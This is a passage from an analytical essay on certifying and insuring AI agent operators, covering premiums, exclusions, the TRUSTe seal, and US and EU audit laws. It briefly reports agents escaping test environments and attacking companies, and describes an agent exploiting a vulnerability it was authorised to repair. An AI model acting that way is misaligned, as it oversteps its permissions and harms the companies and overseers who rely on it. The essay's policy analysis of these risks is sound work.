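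If the insurer does accept the operator, it can charge according to risk. AIUC ties both the cost and the availability of cover to audit results, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A simplified version of the pricing formula that Trout and colleagues propose is

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{adjustments}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

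Insurers usually estimate the probability and severity of losses from past claims, but agents change so fast that old claims are a poor guide. Insurers could test the agent instead. Running it on ordinary tasks shows how often it fails, and red teaming (deliberately trying to make it misbehave) gives an idea of how bad a failure could get. Usage records show the exposure, meaning how much the agent is used. Insurers would then adjust their estimates for the agent's safeguards, its sector, and the chance that one fault hits many customers at once.

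Suppose tests of the two refund agents from the start find one mistaken refund per 5,000 conversations for the careful operator's agent and four for the careless one's. With a million conversations a year and $100 lost per mistake, the expected annual losses are $20,000 and $80,000. At a 20% profit margin and with no adjustments, the premiums are $25,000 and $100,000. Insurance is now worth buying for the careful operator, which it wasn't when the insurer charged both operators $50,000.

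The careful operator pays $75,000 less than its rival for insurance, but it spends $100,000 on precautions, so it still needs buyers who will pay more for a careful agent. The insurer can't make up the difference. If it required $100,000 of precautions to prevent $60,000 of losses, another insurer could win the customer by requiring fewer precautions.

Real discounts tend to be smaller than in this example. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for cyber insurance customers with excellent security, and price differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. A 25% discount on a $50,000 premium is worth $12,500 a year. If the operator loses the discount along with its certificate, the chance of an audit needed to keep it compliant in the previous section's main example falls from 11% to 9%. The discount matters more when the certificate's other benefits are smaller. If they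 are worth $40,000, no audit rate could keep the operator compliant without the discount, but with it, a 53% chance of an audit each year is enough.

The insurer can also keep checking after selling the policy. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating the technical tests every quarter or so, and auditing in two rounds with time in between to fix problems. An operator that didn't fix them would pay more or lose its cover at renewal.

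The harshest sanction is refusing to pay after an accident, which an insurer can do if the policy requires the operator to stay certified and the insurer discovers a lapse. Cyber insurers already have disputes of this kind with customers that misrepresented their certification to ISO 27001, the information security standard, or let it lapse.

Suppose a lapsed operator has a 4% chance of a $1 million loss during the year, and the insurer's investigators would discover the lapse three times out of four. The expected cost of a refused claim is then $30,000, exactly what the operator in the main example saves by lapsing, and nobody has to schedule an audit. But a company with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is only $6,000. If the insurer refuses the claim, the company's customer could also go mostly unpaid, because the company can't cover the damage itself.

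Insurers care about losses they have to pay for. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers' incentives therefore depend on how well liability law works, and that some harms that are spread across society are uninsurable because nobody can sue over them.

### The cover on sale, and the exclusions

ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with a live insurance policy for AI voice agents backed by AIUC-1 certification. Its example of an insurable loss is an agent giving a customer incorrect information. The announcement doesn't give the policy's limit (the most it will pay), its exclusions or the insurer's name.

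A certificate may not mean that the buyer is insured. Stan (2026), in *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*, reported that customers using a certified agent have cover through Lloyd's of London, a market where specialist insurers take on unusual risks. ElevenLabs describes a weaker arrangement, in which insurers offer cover to companies that earn the certificate. A buyer would need to see the policy to know whether the operator bought cover and whether it protects the buyer.

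Several companies sell standalone AI liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, names Munich Re and the start-ups Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker. Limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year. In January, Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation, with cover for autonomous agents (Armilla, 2026). Cowbell, a cyber insurer, says its cyber policy expressly includes AI-related incidents, with limits of up to $10 million. In November it added a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized companies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

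The firm that inspects an agent may not be the one that pays for its mistakes. Armilla is a managing general agent, which means it sells and prices policies on behalf of an insurer, and Chaucer, a Lloyd's underwriter, backed its policy at launch. A firm in this position has less reason to inspect carefully than an insurer using its own money, unless its contract ties its income to the losses. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to do both jobs. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

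Trout and colleagues estimate that even the largest coverage limits are ten to a hundred times too small for the biggest deployments. Insurers are cautious partly because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. They usually protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding some failures of the underlying model.

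Trout and colleagues recommend excluding model failures from cover for now, and their examples of such failures include hallucinations. This exclusion could remove cover when an agent invents a refund policy, which is the kind of error AIUC-1 requires operators to guard against. The insurer would have to work out whether the model or the operator's configuration caused the error, and Trout and colleagues concede that this is often impossible without proper logs.

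Operators have little reason to buy special cover, or to get certified for it, if their ordinary policies already pay. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. But insurers are beginning to exclude AI. In January the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard American policy wording and is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001, introduced an exclusion for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover under general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November such exclusions were spreading through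 general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked their cover.

Other insurers are considering lower limits for AI. Beazley and QBE have proposed wording that would cap payouts for specified AI losses at roughly 10% of the policy's value, according to a Financial Times report cited by Life Insurance International. Beazley said its amendments were still in development and not in any active policy. QBE said its core cyber policy still fully covers losses when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

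Conventional incidents can be hard to define. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to find and repair security holes. The agent might exploit one and expose sensitive data, although nobody broke in. Carrier Management (2026) reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies.

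If no policy applies, the operator may have to pay. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* notes that no jurisdiction treats an agent as a legal person and that the law attributes its actions to its owner. As exclusions spread, insurers therefore gain more influence over operators that want cover. Many operators may want it, since over 90% of business leaders in a Geneva Association survey that Trout and colleagues cite wanted cover tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. But an operator can go without insurance unless a customer or the law requires it.

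### What insurers achieved with earlier technologies

Trout and colleagues point to older technologies that became safer while insurers were promoting standards. They offer these cases as examples of what is possible, not as a prediction. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement the insurers caused.

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when electrical equipment was a new fire hazard. Insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to look for its mark, and building codes later required certified products. In 1996 UL introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous electrical arcing. Government engineers estimated that these devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires, and the US National Electrical Code required them from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000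 in 2019. The code required the devices for most of that period, so the fall is weak evidence of what insurers could have achieved alone.

Car insurers fund crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues credit much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted. The insurers mainly provided information, and manufacturers wanted good ratings because they were competing for customers. This is closer to the case for valuable certificates than to enforcement through premiums. The institute also contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but insurers set it up only after the Second World War, so it can't explain the earlier part of the fall.

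The strongest precedent for pooling claims comes from anaesthesia. Malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, so insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the death rate among patients fell by a factor of ten, to 1 in 100,000, and the share of claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Trout and colleagues report a wide consensus that the project was a major cause. But monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so some of the gain would probably have come anyway.

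After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators formed an institute that inspects plants using staff from other operators and pools incident data. The operators also own a mutual insurer, so each shares in the cost of the others' accidents. The insurer gives premium discounts for good inspection results. Serious incidents have fallen sharply since then, but a federal regulator was also inspecting the same plants. There are far more AI operators than nuclear operators, and most of them don't pay for each other's accidents.

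Nuclear insurers have shown that they can price a risk with little history. They estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated 1 in 20,000.

### Why the insurer has to inspect

Insurance could make a certificate less informative if the insurer doesn't inspect its customers. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, derives this from a model of professional firms that use AI, such as radiology groups and translation agencies. The certificate in the model is a promise to pay damages when an AI error gets through, which shows that the firm's staff still have the skill to catch such errors. Bauer works for a compliance company, and the model uses illustrative values, not data from real firms.

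In the main scenario, the AI fails on 25% of jobs, and the client can prove 60% of the failures that the staff miss. A skilled firm catches about 84% of failures and an unskilled one 17%. If each promises to pay $100,000 per proven failure, the promise costs the skilled firm about $2,400 a job on average and the unskilled firm about $12,400. The promise can therefore serve as a signal of skill, because for some sizes of job only the skilled firm would find it worthwhile.

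Now suppose both firms insure the whole promise with an insurer that hasn't examined either of them. It charges them the same premium, so the promise costs them the same and no longer distinguishes them. Bauer gives a general formula, which with these numbers becomes

$$\text{cost difference} \approx \$10{,}000 \times \left[\,r + (1+\lambda)(1-r)\,q\,\right]$$

where $r$ is the share of the damages that the firm pays itself, $q$ is the chance that the insurer's inspection reveals how skilled the firm is, and $\lambda$ is the insurer's markup. With no inspection and full insurance, the difference is zero. If the firm keeps 40% of the damages and the insurer doesn't inspect, it is $4,000. If the inspection always reveals the firm's skill and the markup is 25%, it rises to $11,500. This is more than without insurance, because the unskilled firm also pays the markup on its larger expected losses.

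A higher insurance limit doesn't solve the problem. A firm that passes 90% of the damages to an insurer could promise ten times as much with the same capital, but it would bear only a tenth of each payment. The two effects cancel exactly, so insurance without inspection doesn't widen the range of jobs over which a given promise can separate skilled from unskilled firms, though it can move that range towards larger jobs.

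The reasoning should also apply to AI operators, because testing updates and capping refunds lower expected damages too. A $50 million policy would then provide little evidence of the operator's care if the insurer had sold it based on the company's revenue.

Bauer also concludes that an insurer acting alone would choose not to pay for inspections, which complicates the case for insurers. An insurer that charges every firm the average price makes extra money on the skilled ones, and inspection would end that extra income. Clients and skilled firms benefit from the inspection, so one of them would have to pay for it. Under AIUC-1 the operator pays for the audit, which fits this result but also creates a risk that auditors will try to please their customers.

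This conclusion is probably too pessimistic. Bauer assumes that the insurer doesn't use inspections to decide whom to accept, but avoiding careless customers is one of the main reasons a real insurer would inspect. Still, the model suggests that an insurer won't pay for inspections just to help buyers choose.

Inspection can also make the promise redundant. The more inspection results clients can see, the less they need the promise to tell firms apart. A public certificate such as AIUC-1 may already make it redundant. If so, insurance would be useful mainly for compensating customers and giving someone a financial reason to keep checking.

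### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record is mixed. When insurers compete hard for customers, one that demands better security can lose business to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues argue that such competition delayed the spread of basic controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, then surged, and premiums rose abruptly in 2020 and 2021. The industry has since agreed on minimum controls, including multi-factor authentication. Insurers can therefore impose a standard across a market, but in this case much of the pressure came after the losses.

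Insurers also had poor information, because they relied on yearly questionnaires whose answers were often wrong and soon out of date. Many now scan a customer's systems from outside, which takes minutes, and some keep scanning during the policy and send alerts. An outside scan would probably reveal less about an AI agent, because its permissions and approval rules are internal. Trout and colleagues hope that model providers and cloud companies will eventually supply this information.

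Some evidence suggests careful insurers have fewer losses. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims and related costs. Among the twenty largest American cyber insurance groups, the best quarter had loss ratios 29% lower than the market on average. The gap between the best and worst quarters of these groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that stricter selection and better advice prevented claims.

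That reading is plausible but far from certain. A quarter of twenty groups is only five, and ranking insurers by their loss ratios guarantees a gap even if the differences come from luck. A wave of large claims would also widen the gap. The reading would be more convincing if the insurers with the strictest security requirements in 2019 had had the lowest losses in 2020.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which losses to insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Insured companies may have been more careful to begin with, or better able to afford security staff. Neither comparison shows which controls prevented claims, and an insurer would need to know that to write good requirements.

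Cyber insurers also bear a small share of the damage. Insurance covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach at an insured company, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. Insurers pass on about half of their premiums to reinsurers, which take on part of the insurers' losses in return. Insurers therefore have less reason to spend money on customers' security, since most of the benefit goes to others.

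Some scholars doubt that insurers can do much as regulators. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, argue that enthusiasts overstate how far insurers control their customers' conduct. Woods and Moore (2020), in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, examined how cyber insurers assess security, prescribe controls and help after an attack, and identified market conditions that limit the effect of these practices. One likely obstacle is that it is expensive for an insurer to research which precautions work, but rivals can copy the resulting requirements for almost nothing.

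Criminals may attack more often if they expect an insurer to pay the ransom, a difficulty that fire and car insurers mostly don't face. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to control criminal misuse of AI and can't replace law enforcement. The problem would be smaller for an agent's own mistakes, such as an invented refund policy, because no attacker stands to gain from the insurance.

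### Pooled data and minimum standards

Trout and colleagues answer that cyber insurers failed to coordinate and that AI insurers could do better. They want insurers to share data on incidents and near misses, use consistent policy wording, and reward operators that meet a robust standard. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Sharing could be easier for AI because hallucination rates, unlike the details of a security breach, don't help attackers or expose personal information. AI data also goes out of date within months, so an insurer gains less by keeping it secret.

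But data that goes out of date quickly is also less useful to share. Anaesthetists could learn from claims several years old because their work changed slowly, whereas a lawsuit over an AI agent may end long after the operator has replaced the model. Shared test results and reports of near misses would arrive sooner, though insurers would still have to find out whether these predict claims.

Minimum standards would deal more directly with price competition, since a careless operator couldn't move to a less demanding insurer. Antitrust law limits what competing insurers can agree among themselves, so Trout and colleagues look to reinsurers and bodies such as the Council of Lloyd's to press insurers to adopt the standards. Reinsurers may have the power to do this if they take on as much of the AI insurance market as they have of the cyber market. But a bad minimum standard would do more damage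 than a bad voluntary one, and AIUC would gain commercially if insurers chose its standard.

Data on insurance claims involving certified agents would most directly test the case for insurers, but the ElevenLabs announcement contains no claims figures. Trout and colleagues expect the first years of the market to show which controls reduce losses and which tests best predict them.

Testing whether certification reduces claims could take a lot of policies. If 2% of uncertified operators make a claim each year and certification halves that rate, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 operators in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to account for careful operators being more likely to get certified. An insurer could still use certificates to set prices if they predict claims, whatever the reason.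 To show that insurers keep operators compliant, researchers would need evidence that operators take more care because of the insurance than they would without it.

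## The case that voluntary certification fails without legal backing

Under a voluntary scheme, each operator decides whether to seek a certificate. Sceptics expect the wrong operators to apply and certifiers to approve them, unless someone with legal power backs the scheme.

Untrustworthy operators have the most to gain from looking trustworthy. Suppose that, of the two refund agents, the careful operator's sells for $450,000 without a certificate because the operator already has a good name, while the careless operator's sells for $300,000. Buyers trust the certificate and pay $500,000 for any agent that has it. Certification is then worth $50,000 a year to the careful operator and $200,000 to the careless one. If anybody can pass the audit for $60,000, only the careless operator will get certified.

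Certifiers usually depend on applicants' fees and earn money only from the operators they admit, which gives them a reason to certify careless ones. Refusing careless operators protects a certifier's reputation in the long run, but it reduces revenue this year, especially if those operators can go to a laxer competitor.

### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe, founded in 1997 as a non-profit, sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, endorsed such private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

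Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seals went to trustworthy sites by comparing sites with and without a seal among roughly half a million of the most visited websites. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited each site. They entered a different e-mail address in every web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloadable programs on virtual computers to look for spyware. They also checked for scams, security exploits and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

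| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among holders | Untrustworthy sites among non-holders |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In the sample, TRUSTe had certified 1.7 of every thousand trustworthy sites and 3.8 of every thousand untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less on seeing the seal.

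One possible explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which could fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with web forms or downloads. The estimated effect shrank by about a third but remained statistically significant.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It also replied that two of the four companies Edelman had singled out were no longer in the programme, and that a third was on its customer list by mistake. The objection about privacy has some force. A site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, because the rules did not limit bundling spyware with downloads or the number of e-mails a site could send. But this also means that the standard left out much of what visitors cared about, and stricter audits against it wouldn't have helped them.

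The share of all members, not only the most visited sites, that were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure rose as the scheme grew, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman applied each site's current rating to the earlier years, so the trend reflects worse sites joining, not members becoming careless after they joined. He suggests that the seal kept its value because some users learn slowly, which let bad later members benefit from the trust that good early ones had earned.

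TRUSTe rarely punished the companies it certified. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints starting in January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet, but litigation by New York's attorney general later showed that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users.

The membership figures add up to about 10,000 site-years, of which perhaps 250 belonged to sites that SiteAdvisor rated badly. Two revocations in 250 site-years is a chance of less than 1% a year. As a rough comparison, the operator in the main example complies only if its chance of losing the certificate after a lapse is at least 5.6%.

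The Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine privacy seal was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Edelman found that its members were slightly more trustworthy than average, but the evidence is thin. Three of the 287 members were untrustworthy. If members had been no better than other sites, the expected number would have been about seven, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. For complex sites, the paper's text reports a positive association between the seal and trustworthiness, while its table shows a negative one. Neither would be statistically significant.

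The commercial result was clearer, and sceptics can point out that TRUSTe's lax seal outlasted BBBOnLine's strict one. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Price probably wasn't the reason, because the two charged about the same, up to $7,000 a year for BBBOnLine and $7,999 for TRUSTe.

The FTC took action against TRUSTe in November 2014, alleging in its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, that TRUSTe had promised to recertify every member each year but had skipped the review in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. If membership stayed near its January 2006 level, TRUSTe would have owed about 11,000 reviews and skipped roughly one in ten. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, kept recertifying members whose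 privacy policies still called it a non-profit.

TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). It paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each skipped review. The order also barred it from misrepresenting its certification process again, and the FTC noted that each violation of a final order could cost up to $16,000. That penalty is a much stronger deterrent, but it applied only after TRUSTe had skipped reviews for years.

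In *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* (2014), three of the five commissioners called annual recertification a "cornerstone" of TRUSTe's service because it helps ensure that companies keep following the rules and don't change their practices without consent. They wanted companies that hold others to account to meet an equally high standard themselves.

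The FTC needed no special law on certification, because skipping a promised review is ordinary deception. The same rule would presumably apply if a certifier of AI agents advertised quarterly tests and didn't run them. But a certifier can avoid such a charge by promising less. TRUSTe's terms even told users not to rely on its certificates.

### Which laws reach agent operators

Edelman suggested holding certifiers liable for negligently approving a bad site, or publishing the complaints they receive. Lawmakers have mostly chosen other remedies for AI. Several apply only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, so they don't cover a company that builds a refund agent on someone else's model.

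| Remedy | Does it reach agent operators? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State-approved verifiers (California's SB 813) | Yes, but taking part is voluntary | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
| Annual audits (Illinois's SB 315) | Only if they are also large frontier developers | Signed; audits from January 2028 |
| Federal evaluator bills | No, frontier developers only | Not law |
| Conformity assessment (EU AI Act) | Yes, for high-risk uses | Law; start dates have been moving |
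| Procurement rules | Those that sell to the public body concerned | Vary by buyer |
| False Claims Act | Those that sell to the US federal government | In force |

### Certificates that count in court

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a state approves to check AI systems. The idea's main promoter is Fathom, a non-profit. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies would opt in to certification against a heightened standard of care and get some protection from liability in return.

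The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version of the bill offered certified developers a rebuttable presumption. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, the court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

This protection raises the benefit of holding a certificate. Suppose an operator has a 5% chance each year of facing a $1 million claim, and the presumption cuts its chance of losing in court from 50% to 20%. The protection is then worth $15,000 a year. In the main example, no audit rate could keep the operator compliant when the certificate's other benefits came to only $40,000. With the protection added, a 44% chance of an audit each year is enough. The presumption also gives an injured person's lawyers a reason to look for a lapse, because proving one could win the case.

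California dropped the presumption before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Companies don't have to hire an IVO, and nobody yet knows how much weight judges and juries will give a certificate.

The act does more to address certifiers' incentives. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state agency in charge must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, covering misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor records. An IVO could then lose its approval much as an operator can lose its certificate, so the compliance condition applies to it too.

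A companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers from January 2029. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of controls "necessary for compliance with state law". If the register uses the same definition, a purely private audit against AIUC-1 might not count as a covered audit.

Other states are taking mostly small steps in the same direction. Fathom (2026) reported in April that Virginia has told a legislative commission to evaluate the IVO framework and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot programme. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license IVOs. In Ohio, a draft bill includes the presumption that California dropped, according to Citizen Portal's account of a committee hearing.

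### Compulsory audits and assessments

Operators cannot opt out of a compulsory audit. Illinois was the first state to require one for frontier models, in a law signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor annually, publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send it to the state. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other.

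Penalties under the act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens can't sue. If an audit has a 50% chance of finding a lapse, the expected fine for a first lapse is at most $500,000, or 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which the duty begins. A company of that size could easily save more by neglecting its safety work, so the published report may deter it more than the fine does.

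The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the developer decides what to promise on most of them. An audit against a modest framework is therefore easier to pass, a weakness similar to TRUSTe's.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess large AI developers and their models. The developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

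The reporting duty matters because a developer in a purely private scheme can keep a bad result quiet and hire someone else. But the draft lets the government block a model only for very large dangers: more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An agent that leaks customer records would fall far below that threshold.

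Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise its draft after such criticism. Fathom (2026), which supports the FRONTIER Act, says it would build a competitive market of independent verifiers. Given what happened to BBBOnLine, competition seems likely to help only if a verifier loses more from a lax approval than it earns in fees.

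The EU AI Act applies further down the supply chain. Before putting a high-risk AI system on the market, its supplier must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the act's requirements. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness, so the rule covers agents that do either but generally not agents that handle refunds. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

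Most of these companies assess themselves, though. An independent body must assess only some systems, such as certain biometric ones and AI built into products that already need outside inspection. For a typical hiring agent, the act therefore punishes a false declaration with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but does not require an outside audit. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses listed in the act and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

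### Selling to the government

Governments can also use their purchasing to create demand for certificates. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance or procurement requirements. A procurement requirement can greatly increase the benefit of a certificate, because an operator that loses its certificate loses the whole contract, not just a price premium. The US defence department already requires some contractors to certify their cybersecurity at one of several levels. At the Ohio hearing, a witness expected public schools and health-care purchasers to be among the first to prefer AI vendors with an IVO's mark.

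An operator that lies to win a federal contract also risks liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice announced a $4.6 million settlement with MORSECORP, a defence contractor that had reported a cybersecurity score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant later told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure for almost a year, and by then it had received a subpoena.

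If the government's loss equals the company's gain, triple damages alone deter a lie only when the chance of getting caught is above one in three. The False Claims Act raises that chance by letting whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. Employees often know about a lapse long before an auditor does, so a reward of this size could raise the detection rate more than an extra audit. An operator that won federal work by citing a certificate it no longer deserved might face the same liability, if the certificate mattered to the government's decision to pay.

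### Objections to legal backing

Legal backing can lock in a weak standard. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, which few legislatures could match. Endorsing a certification scheme too early could also help bad companies defend themselves in court. Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without users' consent, held TRUSTe's seal in January 2006. It faced lawsuits from the FTC, New York's attorney general and consumers. If courts had presumed that certified companies took reasonable care, the seal might have helped its defense.

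The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection to AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that registering auditors was premature without objective standards for judging their work, and would produce audits of questionable quality. A supporter replied that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI. California's SB 813 leaves the criteria to an agency, which must review them regularly and consider existing private standards. This avoids fixing the criteria in statute, but an agency's criteria can also become outdated.

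Even a good standard can be impossible to enforce perfectly. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator that sees only an AI system's test results. Providers pay a fee to enter the market, and what they can earn there depends on those results. The regulator wants every compliant provider to find entry worthwhile and every non-compliant one to stay out. Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if mixing non-compliant systems at random never produces a compliant one. (In mathematical terms, the non-compliant distributions of results must form a closed, convex set.)

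An ordinary checklist can break this rule. Suppose an agent must handle at least 90% of refunds and 90% of complaints correctly. Model A gets 99% of refunds right but only 85% of complaints, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. An operator that sends each conversation to A or B at random gets 92% right on both counts and passes. But its expected income is the average of what it would earn with A alone and with B alone. If the regulator sets the terms so that an operator using either model alone can't recover the entry fee, an operator using both can't either. The regulator must therefore let in some operators that fail or keep out some that pass. An auditor that also inspects the configuration could see both models, so the result is strongest against rules that rely on test scores alone.

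Legal protection can also discourage precautions that the standard doesn't require. In the earlier example, the presumption cut the operator's chance of losing a $1 million case from 50% to 20%. Without the presumption, a $20,000 precaution that removed a 5% annual chance of such an accident would be worth buying, because it would save the operator $25,000 a year on average. With the presumption, it would save only $10,000, so a certified operator would skip it unless the standard required it. This is moral hazard again, except that injured customers bear the loss instead of an insurer. SB 813's weaker wording reduces the problem, but it also reduces the incentive to get certified.

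Compliance costs are a bigger burden for small firms. If an audit and its paperwork cost $50,000, they take 5% of the revenue of a company with $1 million in sales, but 0.05% for one with $100 million. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) gives examples of high compliance costs, including California's own estimate of $55 billion for initial compliance with its consumer privacy law. Illinois avoids the problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its audits. The same threshold in a law for agent operators would exempt most of them, including the small and careless ones that worry sceptics.

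O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some legal duties carry an automatability trigger, so that they take effect only once automation has pushed the cost of complying below a set level. They expect AI systems to take over much of the compliance work, such as running evaluations, compiling transparency reports, monitoring for incidents and notifying regulators. Legislators could then pass rules early with less risk of crushing start-ups. The two agree on this although they describe themselves as generally on opposite sides of the argument over regulating AI.

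Cheaper compliance would also make certificates easier to enforce. If automation cut the yearly compliance cost in the main example from $30,000 to $10,000, the audit probability needed to keep the operator compliant would fall from 11% to under 3%.

The savings would be uneven, however. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the substantive cost of changing a product to meet a standard, and they expect some costs to remain despite automation. An AI tool can write up the refund agent's test results, but if the standard requires a person to approve large refunds, the operator still has to employ that person. Somebody also has to decide when the trigger has been met. Operators would have reason to call the tools inadequate, and sellers would have reason to exaggerate what the tools can do, so the government would need its own tests. Until the trigger is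 met, careless operators would face no duty, even if their agents were already causing harm.

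## How tiers can be set so that operators sort themselves honestly

A single standard works poorly when agents differ a lot in risk. A $50,000 audit may be unaffordable for a start-up whose agent quotes opening hours, yet too superficial for an agent that moves a bank's money. AIUC-1 handles this through scope and optional requirements. A certifier could instead offer tiers of certificate, each with its own requirements, checks and benefits, and let operators choose among them. Careless operators would also want the top certificate, so the certifier has to design the tiers to make a lower one the best choice for them.

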